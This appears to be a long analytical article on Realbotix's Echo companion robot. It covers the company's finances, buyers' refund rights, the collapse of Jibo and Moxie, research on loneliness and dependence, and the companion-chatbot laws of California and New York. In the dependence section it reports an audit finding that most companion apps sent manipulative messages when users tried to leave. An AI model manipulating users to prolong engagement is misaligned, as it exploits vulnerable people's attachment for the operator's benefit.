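### Why the first run will not pay the bills

Selling all 250 robots in the first run would bring in about $4.2 million, more than 20 times what Realbotix LLC earned in the nine months to June. In the April to June quarter, the group kept 24% of its revenue after production costs. At that margin, the first run would leave about $1 million, which would cover less than two months of the group's operating expenses.

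Echo's margin should be better than the earlier figure, which included the cost of expanding production and a one-off accounting adjustment. Even if Realbotix kept half of each sale price, the first run would cover only about three and a half months of spending. To cover a full year at the mid-2026 rate, it would have to sell about 870 robots. The plan for 1,000 in 2027 may therefore reflect the company's need for revenue as much as its production capacity.

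Subscriptions from 250 owners would help a little, bringing in about $60,000 a year if everyone chose the cheapest plan and $600,000 if everyone chose the most expensive.

Reservation fees would help even less. If customers reserved all 225 tabletop robots, the fees would total $44,775, enough to cover about two days of the group's operating expenses. If the parts for one Echo Tabletop cost $4,000, Realbotix would need $900,000 to buy parts for 225 robots, about 20 times the total fees. It will have to get the money from investors, lenders or customers who pay in advance.

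### When buyers pay, and whether they can get it back

The $199 matters less to a buyer than when Realbotix asks for the other $11,751 or $11,950. If all 225 tabletop buyers paid in full early in 2027, the company would receive about $2.7 million, enough to cover more than four months of the group's operating expenses. Until their robots arrived, the buyers would in effect be lending it that money without interest or security.

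The published accounts of the launch do not state when the balance is due or how refunds work. In August, before the launch, Kiguel described a plan for "a deposit that reserves a buyer's place in line." That somewhat supports counting the $199 toward the price, but the buyer is bound by the terms at checkout.

Realbotix would not be unusual in asking for full payment before shipping. 1X requires Neo buyers to pay the full balance before it accepts their order. It can also cancel a reservation for any reason, but must then refund the full deposit. A Realbotix buyer should look for the same refund promise, because a small company may discontinue a model or cancel an order if production goes badly.

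Before delivering its earlier robots, Realbotix sent customers video of the finished robot moving and arranged several video meetings so that it could make adjustments. An Echo buyer would be safest paying the balance only after a similar check has shown that the robot exists. Buyers can ask for this arrangement, though Realbotix may not be able to afford it for every customer.

Paying by credit card gives some extra protection. Under federal law, a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, but generally has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Someone who pays in February for a robot due in September could miss that deadline. Many card companies allow longer under their own rules, often counting from the promised delivery date, so buyers may want to check their card's rules before paying.

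### The federal rule on late shipment

The FTC's Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule covers most goods that Americans order online. A seller must have a reasonable basis for the shipping date it advertises. If it gives no date, it must expect to ship within 30 days of receiving a complete order.

Realbotix advertises shipping in the second half of 2027, so its deadline would be 31 December 2027 unless it promises a buyer an earlier date. A production schedule, supply contracts and a working assembly line would help show that the date was reasonable, though the company doesn't have to prove that nothing could go wrong.

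If it cannot meet the date, it must tell the buyer and offer a choice between waiting and a full refund. What happens if the buyer doesn't reply depends on the length of the delay:

- **Up to 30 days:** silence counts as agreement. If Realbotix wrote in December that Mila would ship on 20 January, a buyer who ignored the message would stay in the queue.
- **More than 30 days, or no definite date:** silence doesn't count as agreement. Realbotix would have to cancel the order and refund the money unless the buyer agreed to wait or the robot shipped within 30 days of the original date.
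- **Any further delay:** Realbotix would need the buyer's express agreement, or it would have to refund the money.

Refunds are generally due within seven working days. The seller has to return the money itself, so store credit is not enough.

The rule clearly covers someone who has ordered a robot and paid for all or part of it, but it is less clear whether it covers the $199 fee. It should if the fee is part payment on an order, but if the fee only buys a place in a queue, Realbotix could argue that the buyer hasn't ordered anything yet. State consumer law might still help, though few people would go to court over $199.

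The FTC enforces the rule, and individual buyers cannot sue under it. A refund also depends on the company having the money. If Realbotix LLC went bankrupt, its customers would be paid after lenders with a claim on specific assets. American bankruptcy law gives some priority to consumers who have paid for household goods they never received, but only for the first $3,800 each. That would cover the reservation fee but less than a third of the price of an Echo Tabletop, and there may be no money left even for customers with priority.

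### What happened to Jibo and Moxie

A company can also fail after delivery. A talking robot may then stop working, unlike an ordinary appliance, because much of its software runs on remote computers that someone has to pay for.

Jibo was a small tabletop robot with a body that swivelled as it talked and a round screen for a face. Cynthia Breazeal, a robotics researcher at MIT, founded the company that made it. Customers began ordering it through a crowdfunding campaign in 2014 and expected it in late 2015, but it did not ship until autumn 2017, at a retail price of $899. The company raised about $70 million from investors but laid off most of its staff in 2018 and sold its technology. In early 2019 the robots told their owners that their servers would soon shut down. The robots lost many of their abilities, though another company later bought the technology.

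Moxie, a talking robot for children, ended more suddenly. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told customers it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. Moxie cost $799 and could not hold a conversation without the company's cloud service. Embodied warned that it could not refund most buyers and that the robots would soon stop working, which left parents to explain the loss to children who had treated Moxie as a friend.

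Embodied then released OpenMoxie, free software that lets a home computer do the work of the company's servers. It kept some Moxies talking, though someone in the household had to set it up and conversations still required an OpenAI account.

Even a well-funded company can fail in this market, as Jibo did after raising several times what Tokens.com paid for Simulacra. Embodied is the closer parallel to Realbotix because it was waiting on one deal for the money it needed. Realbotix is also relying heavily on a single transaction, though it has other possible sources of money, including further share sales.

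### What an Echo could still do

If Realbotix closed and shut down its servers, an Echo would probably stop talking. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would still be available, but the robot could not use them without the Robot Configuration App. Running a model on the owner's own computer would not help if the app still depended on Realbotix's servers.

The motors would still work, so a skilled programmer who knew the format of the app's commands could in principle write a replacement app. Realbotix could make this much easier by promising to publish the format, or to release an offline version of the app, if it ever stopped supporting the robot. Preparing that release now would be far easier than doing so in a company's last weeks, when the engineers may already have left.

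Mila's character might outlast the robot if Realbotix lets owners export her description and memories as ordinary text. Another chatbot could then use them to continue in much the same character on a phone, though it would probably sound different and would not have Mila's face. This would be one advantage of Kiguel's decision to keep the AI outside the robot.

Another company might buy the business and keep the servers running, but it could then raise the subscription price or support only newer models. An owner with an $11,950 robot would have little bargaining power. Realbotix also does all repairs itself, so if its technicians were gone, an owner might be unable to replace parts such as the servo that closes an Echo's mouth, even if the robot could still talk.

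## Does a companion robot relieve loneliness?

People often feel less lonely right after talking with an AI companion, but trials lasting several weeks have found little or no lasting benefit. Studies of social robots among older adults report larger improvements, though many of them had no comparison group. None of these studies tested Echo, and they offer little evidence on whether a lifelike robot relieves loneliness better than the same companion on a phone, the question that matters most to someone deciding whether to spend $11,950.

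### What Kiguel's claim would require

Kiguel presents Echo as company for lonely people that doesn't replace human contact, and told Koetsier that Realbotix's AI "builds a connection with the human." The strongest argument for this is that a robot could keep people company when nobody else is available. A widower may see his daughter on Sundays and speak to almost no one during the week. A robot that remembers him and asks about his day could fill some of his weekday evenings, and he would still see his daughter.

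If Kiguel is right, owners should become less lonely and still spend as much time with other people as before. Researchers measure loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants, separately from social isolation, an actual lack of contact with other people. Someone who sees few people and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely. A robot therefore can't reduce isolation just by providing conversation, and it could even leave its owner less lonely but more isolated.

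Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone," and people rate how often they feel that way. In a short version, people rate how often they lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated. Some researchers measure actual contact with the Lubben scale, which is based on how many relatives and friends a person hears from and can rely on.

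Studies measure loneliness on different scales, so researchers often give results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If a companion lowered loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, the average user would be less lonely than about 58% of people without one.

### Relief right after a conversation

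The most favourable evidence on companion software comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a set of experiments that the Journal of Consumer Research published in 2026. In one, people spent 15 minutes using a chatbot, talking with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 among those who used the chatbot, an effect size of 0.25, and by nearly the same amount among those who talked with a person. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. But the groups were small, with 54 people using the chatbot and 46 talking with a person. That person was a stranger typing in the same online study, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as a friend would.

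In a second experiment, people talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness was about 6 points lower after a chat than before it, an effect size of 0.20. A control group that only answered the study's questions, which took about a minute and a half a day, also became less lonely over the week. People who had just finished a chat were less lonely than the control group, but the gap did not grow. The chats seem to have relieved loneliness each day, but the relief did not seem to build up over the week. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because they answered the same questions just before and after each chat.

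De Freitas and colleagues then compared a caring companion with a formal assistant. Both used the same language model and differed mainly in their written instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, mostly because people felt the companion had listened to them. The instructions Realbotix writes for Mila could therefore matter as much to an Echo owner as the choice between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

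### Trials lasting several weeks

Four longer trials have been less encouraging. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran one with ChatGPT, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika, a popular companion app, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested Sam, a supportive chatbot they had built, and UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) summarises that trial. In the largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted an AI model to be warmer or colder towards the user.

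| Trial | Participants | Length and daily use | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 first-year students | 2 weeks, 8 to 10 messages | Texting another student, or writing one sentence in a journal | No better than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks, about 5 minutes | Text and two kinds of voice | Slight fall overall, but no group without a chatbot |
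| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes on weekdays | Warmer and colder versions of the AI | No discernible benefit |

In the UBC trial, only students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it. The trial is therefore the most direct challenge to the idea that a lonely person mainly needs a good listener. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people also need to give support, which they can't really do with a chatbot. Another psychologist, Nicholas Epley, told Fortune (2026) that a conversation with a chatbot doesn't give people the sense "of being known by another person."

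Texting a student had some advantages unrelated to the conversation. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party, and a third of the people who texted a student exchanged contact details at the end. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for Sam to help.

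Guingrich and Graziano's trial is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. About 78 people in each group finished it, and a trial of that size is likely to detect only an effect size of about 0.45 or more. It would probably have missed an effect of 0.2, like the one De Freitas and colleagues found right after chats.

The OpenAI and MIT trial can't show whether ChatGPT reduced loneliness, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain this. People who spoke with ChatGPT were slightly less lonely than those who typed, which is mildly encouraging for a talking robot, but the advantage faded with longer daily use. People who used it longest each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may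 have led to the longer use.

Kirk and colleagues also tested memory, which Kiguel treats as central to the connection between owner and robot. Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered earlier conversations, but its memory had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health. Memory might matter more over a year than over four weeks, but this result doesn't show that a robot will relieve loneliness because it remembers details about its owner.

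### Why surveys can't show cause

Surveys often find that people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey, published in November, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who treated it as a friend reported more loneliness.

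The companion may have made its users lonelier, or lonely people may have been more likely to try one. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also have led to both the loneliness and the companion use. A survey taken only once can't separate these explanations.

The link between app use and loneliness can be misleading. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones use a companion app, compared with a quarter of the rest. Even if the app has no effect, 46% of its users will be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. If the app then relieves the loneliness of 30 users, 37% of users will still be lonely, so the survey would make the app look harmful even though it helped.

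Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the companion, so the groups should be about equally lonely at the start.

### Social robots and older adults

Studies of robots have found larger reductions in loneliness than studies of software. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 19 studies of social robots among older adults. On average, loneliness fell by 0.59 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of a 15-minute chat.

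Eleven of the 19 studies had no control group, so some of their participants might have improved anyway. People often join a study when they feel particularly bad, and researchers' visits also provide company. The eight studies with control groups found an even larger average effect, 0.88, but the true average could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.71. Results also varied enormously between studies, so some robots probably helped a great deal in some settings, while others did little or nothing. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that found no significant benefit from robot pets.

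*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes several newer studies. In one, 30 older people who lived alone had an AI care robot for two months and became less lonely, isolated and depressed than 30 others without one. This result is among the most encouraging for Kiguel, because the participants were the kind of people Echo might help and they also became less isolated. Users of another robot, Hyodol, reported slightly less loneliness, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. A study of 15 people with a robot called LOVOT found improvements but had no control group.

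A robot can also help by putting its owner in touch with people. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a four-week trial in and around Tokyo with 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone. The robot, BOCCO emo, helped participants talk with relatives and human operators and reminded them of daily tasks. If a robot like that relieves loneliness, much of the relief may come from the people its owner talks with through it. Echo would be more useful to many families if it could also connect people, for example by prompting a parent to call a grandchild.

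*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* counts three randomised trials in care homes. In one, Banks and colleagues (2008) arranged for residents of American care homes to have weekly visits from either a living dog or AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Both groups became less lonely than residents who had no visits, and the researchers found no clear difference between the dog and the robot. But the trial had only 38 participants, and a weekly visit is more of an occasion for a care home resident than having a robot on the kitchen table.

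### ElliQ in New York

New York State's programme is the best-known use of a companion robot in ordinary homes. In August 2023 the state's Office for the Aging announced that ElliQ, a tabletop robot with a lamp-like head, had reduced loneliness by 95%. It also reported that people used the robot more than 30 times a day, six days a week.

The reported 95% reduction in loneliness more likely means that 95% of the users who answered said the robot had helped than that their loneliness had almost disappeared. That 95% could include people who felt only slightly better. The figure came from users' own reports, without a control group of similar people who were waiting for a robot. Many users were probably also grateful for a free device that they wanted to keep.

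The people who answered may not have been typical either. Suppose 100 people receive a robot, 40 lose interest and don't answer, and 95% of the other 60 say it helps. That is 57 of the original 100, which is still good but much less striking. An agency that chooses participants it expects to benefit will also get better results than a company that sells to anyone.

The usage figures are more convincing than the loneliness figure, because people rarely keep talking to a device they dislike. Such frequent use suggests that some older people will accept a robot as part of daily life. But 30 interactions a day could include many requests for weather reports or reminders, and frequent use doesn't show that someone is less lonely.

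### Whether a body does more than a voice or screen

In a fair test, researchers would give one group a lifelike robot and another group the same character on a tablet, with the same language model, memory and hours of conversation. They would measure loneliness and contact with other people for several months. None of the trials above made this comparison. Realbotix is in a good position to run such a test, because every robot comes with a digital twin.

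If a body added a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The robot group would then need nearly twice as many robots as the 225 tabletop units in Echo's first run. With 100 people in each group, researchers could detect a benefit of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the benefit were too small to detect in a trial of that size, the robot's price would be hard to justify.

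Research on outcomes other than loneliness gives some reason to expect a body to help. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with characters on screens. People generally liked robots more and found them more persuasive when they were in the room. Most of the experiments were short, so novelty may explain part of the difference.

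Kidd and Breazeal (2008), in *Robots at home*, ran a longer test in which 45 people who wanted to lose weight recorded their food and exercise. Those with a small robot coach kept recording for about 51 days on average, compared with 36 for those with similar software on a computer and 27 for those with paper. A robot on the table may be harder to ignore than an app. For a lonely person, that could mean more conversation, though the study didn't measure loneliness.

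A robot's body may also disappoint people if they expect it to respond to touch and it doesn't. *Are physically embodied social agents better than disembodied social agents?* (Lee et al., 2006) found that people responded better to a physical robot than to an on-screen version when they could touch the robot. When they couldn't, the advantage disappeared or reversed. Echo's owner can touch its silicone face, but the robot has no arms to hug with and probably can't feel the touch.

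Much of the evidence on social robots comes from machines that people hold or stroke. Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a furry robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some residents had the working seal, some had the same seal switched off, and others had their usual care. The working seal improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it was better than the switched-off seal only at holding people's attention. Much of the benefit for those residents may have come from having something soft to hold, so a talking robot head on a table would have to help in another way.

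Echo's human face might help by making the robot seem more like a person. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had done more for their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate measure of social health did not improve. A lifelike face might therefore lead owners to rate Echo more highly without changing their lives much.

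### Dependence

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that people can grow attached to a companion without benefiting from it. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose over the month, and were higher with the warmer versions of the AI. Meanwhile, the warmer versions' lead over the colder ones in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale to 4 by the twentieth conversation.

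About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm AI instead of political ones with a cold AI, one more would show this pattern. An Echo owner's conversations would probably be closer to the warm, emotional kind.

There are good replies to this objection. The pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction, and people also miss pets and holidays. Attachment is a normal part of any companionship that works. In the UBC trial, few students kept talking to Sam after the study ended. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, word games were more habit-forming than Replika. Most people who try a companion evidently don't become dependent on it.

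Someone who spends $11,950 on a companion is likely to be more committed than a paid volunteer, and companies earn more when customers find it hard to stop using a product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit that found five of six companion apps used manipulative messages when users tried to say goodbye. There is no evidence that Echo does this. Its monthly hour limits could keep use moderate, but could also give Realbotix a reason to encourage longer conversations and sell a larger plan. Buyers could check how the robot responds when someone tries to end a conversation.

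### Displacement of human contact

Kiguel's claim depends heavily on Echo adding to human contact rather than replacing it, and two recent studies give reason to doubt that AI always does. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. As with the Gallup survey, this doesn't show that chatbots were the cause, because people may turn to a chatbot after their social life has shrunk. The follow-up also lost more than 60% of the original participants.

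Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer stronger causal evidence in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group was 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment.

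Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. An Echo owner could lose this kind of contact. For example, a father who can ask Mila how to reset the boiler has one less reason to phone his son.

The effect was small, and people dropped out of the one-day group more often, which could have distorted the comparison. All the participants were also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may not have been very attached to it.

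Some people have very little human contact for a robot to displace. If nobody is going to call in the evening, talking to a robot replaces watching television. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant harm to relationships from three weeks of using Replika. After one and two weeks, its users reported a stronger wish for company than the group that played word games. That wish could encourage someone to call a friend, but it could also mean that the chatbot left them unsatisfied. *Self-Expansion Through AI (2026)*, a review of earlier research, describes a greater risk of displacement and loneliness from heavy, emotionally dependent use among people who already lack strong human support. The people with the least contact may therefore benefit most from a robot but also face the greatest risk.

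Owners can also lose human contact because other people call and visit less. A daughter who has bought her father an $11,950 companion robot may feel less guilty about skipping a visit. Trials with students don't measure this effect. Families who buy an Echo could guard against it by keeping up their usual calls and visits.

### Deception of people with dementia

Most Echo owners will know that they are talking to a machine, but someone with dementia may not realize this, or may forget it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that a robot pet can greatly benefit its owner only if the owner mistakes it for a real animal, and that encouraging this mistake is wrong. This objection is stronger for a robot that has a human face and name and asks aloud how its owner slept.

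One reply is that comfort doesn't always require a false belief. People cry at films without thinking the actors have died, and some people with dementia enjoy a doll whether or not they take it for a baby. Another is that the comfort is real even if the friendship isn't, and that repeatedly correcting someone who can't remember the correction may be cruel. Both are reasonable when a person enjoys a robot and nobody lies to them about what it is.

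They are weaker if the mistake leads to worry or bad decisions. Someone who believes Mila is a guest may stay up to keep her company or be frightened by a stranger in the house. They may also tell relatives they had a visitor that day, which could hide that nobody came. A trial with a relative present would show how a parent reacts, but the reaction may change as the dementia progresses. Families should be ready to remove the robot if it causes distress.

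### How far the results apply to Echo

Most of the discouraging trials involved students or working-age adults, so they are weaker evidence about older people who rarely leave the house. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC trial's senior author, suggested that AI companions might still be valuable for isolated elderly people. The encouraging robot studies involved people more like this, but the robots were very different from Echo. Echo could therefore plausibly help some isolated older people, but these studies can't show how many or by how much.

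The amount of conversation matters too. Participants in the software trials typically talked for 5 to 15 minutes a day, which even the cheapest Echo plan would cover. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes, and the largest Echo plan allows about seven times that. None of the trials tested such heavy use, and its effects could be quite different, especially on an owner's contact with other people.

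Echo's owners will also keep it for much longer than any of these trials lasted. Its appeal may fade after the first month, as the warmer AI's did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Newer language models should hold better conversations than the models in these trials, some of which date from 2024. Better conversation may not be enough to relieve loneliness, since Sam showed more empathy than the students' human partners and still didn't make anyone less lonely.

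Echo's slower exchanges could make it less effective at relieving loneliness. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews with 25 people in London and Osaka about a companion robot that used a language model. The interviewees liked the idea of company but worried about delays, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation, all of which could also affect Echo.

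A family that tries a chatbot on a tablet first can borrow the researchers' methods by asking the parent the three short UCLA questions before the trial and after a month, and by counting the parent's calls and visits. If loneliness falls and the count holds steady, the parent may already have most of what Echo could offer. If the parent likes the conversations but keeps forgetting the tablet, a robot that stays in view on the table might be worth considering.

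## Which laws cover a robot that befriends its owner?

California's law on AI companions almost certainly covers Echo Tabletop, and New York's probably does. Both require the robot's operator to refer users who talk about suicide to crisis services. New rules on children take effect in both states in 2027 and will probably force Realbotix to check users' ages. In Illinois, a robot's facial recognition could violate a biometric privacy law if it scans a visitor. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these laws to a humanoid companion yet.

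### California's definition

California has regulated "companion chatbots" since January 2026. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, has three parts:

1. The product must be an AI system with a "natural language interface." Owners talk to Echo, so it has one.
2. It must give "adaptive, human-like responses." Any of the three language models does this.
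3. It must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by having human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions." Echo has a human face and is meant to remember earlier conversations.

The definition depends on what a product can do, regardless of what its maker intended. In *Adam's Law*, a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Echo fits the definition more clearly because Realbotix sells it for companionship.

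SB 243 exempts some voice-operated devices, but the exemption would not cover a robot that remembers its owner's sister and asks after her. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims summarises it as exempting stand-alone consumer devices that process voice commands, but the statute's wording is much narrower. The device must be a "speaker and voice command interface" that acts as a virtual assistant, and it must not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user." A kitchen speaker that sets timers would qualify. The digital twin is also outside the exemption because it isn't a stand-alone device.

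Another exception covers bots used only for customer service or a business's operations. It could cover an Echo Full Body at a hotel desk but would not cover one in a guest's home. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that borderline cases may depend on subjective judgements, such as whether repeated customer conversations count as "sustained."

### New York's definition

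New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship," and friendship is enough. The full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), requires such a system to do all of the following:

- remember earlier conversations and preferences to personalise later ones
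- ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions"
- keep up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Echo's advertised memory meets the first condition, and ordinary conversation with an owner would meet the third. The second is less certain because Realbotix has not explained whether its characters start conversations. If Mila asks "Did you sleep badly?" without a cue, she meets the second condition. If she only responds to her owner, Realbotix could argue that the law doesn't apply.

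New York's law has no exception for voice devices. Its definition also lists "emotional recognition algorithms," including software that analyses facial movement. Realbotix advertises something close to this for Vinci.

### What the operator must do

| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and every three hours in a long one |
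| Talk of suicide or self-harm | Keep and publish a protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect it and refer the user to crisis services |
| Reporting | Yearly, from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Warning about children | Tell users that companions may not suit some minors | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

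Echo may not need California's notice, because a reasonable person can see that an armless torso on a table is a machine. Its digital twin might need the notice if it sounds enough like a person over the phone. New York's notice applies in both cases, and Mila could give it aloud.

The suicide protocol takes more care to implement on a robot than in an app. An app can show a hotline number on the screen, but Echo Tabletop has no screen, so it would have to speak the number or send it to the owner's phone. The protocol also depends on accurate speech recognition. If the software mishears a quiet remark about suicide as something harmless, the language model won't detect the risk and Realbotix won't know about it.

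Operators must report yearly to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals and describing the protocols, without personal information about users. Realbotix would need a count of referrals from every robot in the state. It could still keep its promise that conversation history will stay on the robot or a paired device if each robot sent only that number.

### Children

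California and New York both passed stricter rules for children in autumn 2026. California's law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that excludes children has to do little more than check ages and publish how it does so. One that admits them must meet a long list of requirements from 1 July 2027, and Realbotix plans to ship in the second half of that year. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), long-term memory must be off by default, and children may talk for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits. The operator must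 also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming feelings or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

Those limits remove much of what makes Echo a companion, so Realbotix would probably do better to exclude children in California. If it allowed them, it would be exempt from independent audits until 2032, because the exemption covers operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue and the whole Realbotix group earned under $1 million in nine months.

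New York's new law starts on 1 January 2027 and covers more products. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI that converses "via writing or sound" and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It doesn't matter whether the system remembers anything or asks about feelings, so the doubt about Mila's questions disappears. Operators may not offer a dozen "unsafe" features to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. Several of these features are central to Echo:

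- suggesting that the companion has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions
- asking unprompted questions about feelings
- using personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before.

An adult in New York would therefore have to prove their age before Mila could remember personal details such as their sister's name. Ticking a box marked "over 18" isn't enough. The operator must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that doesn't rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

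Both laws suit a phone better than a tabletop robot. Eichen and Leong explain that operators of apps in California will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. That signal describes the account holder, so a grandmother's account will indicate an adult even when her eight-year-old grandson is talking to the robot. Echo could in principle use its cameras to estimate the speaker's age, and California's proposed regulations allow facial analysis for this purpose, but the robot would then have to analyse the face of everyone who spoke to it.

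New York's law could also be a problem for Sally, the robot that the Salamanca school district bought and then put on hold. The law bars a companion from implying to a minor that it has "an authority figure role," which is roughly what a teacher has. The exemptions for research and technical assistance apply only to systems that can't discuss anything else.

Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post, found no ruling or regulation that applied the law to a particular product. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). For example, the law bans flattery, but it's unclear whether Mila would break it by praising a child's drawing.

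### Who is responsible, Realbotix or the model's supplier

California places the duties on whoever "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state." Realbotix LLC fits that description well because it sells the robot, writes the character and charges for the Robot Configuration App. If Mila runs on Claude, Anthropic supplies the words to Realbotix's software rather than directly to the user.

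If the owner connected a personal account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that company would be easier to treat as a second operator, because the owner would also be its customer. New York's wording, "operates for or provides an AI companion to a user," is similarly open to argument. No court appears to have decided how these duties divide when one company supplies the character and another the model. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but that case concerns OpenAI's own chatbot, so it may not settle the question.

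Whatever the legal answer, Realbotix can't safely leave suicide prevention to the model. Leading models usually respond to talk of suicide by suggesting a crisis line, but their makers update them, and an owner can switch between them. Realbotix would need its own check that works with all three. It could ask a supplier to share the cost of a claim, but such an agreement wouldn't normally stop an injured user from suing Realbotix.

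New York's definition of an operator also mentions "any member, affiliate, subsidiary or beneficial owner" of a business. A broad reading could include Realbotix Corp. and even Intima LLC, which has no part in making Echo, while a narrow one would include an affiliate only if it provides the companion itself. The new children's law lets courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure would block recovery. Splitting an adult business from a robot business has an obvious commercial purpose, so the split alone probably wouldn't meet that test.

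The children's law also voids contract terms that shift liability to someone in exchange for letting them use the product. So Realbotix probably couldn't use its terms of service to make a grandmother legally responsible for keeping her grandson away from Mila.

### Illinois and the visitor's face

Suppose an Echo owner in Chicago invites a neighbour for coffee. The robot turns towards her, measures her face and compares it with the faces it has saved. She never agreed to this and may not know that its eyes contain cameras.

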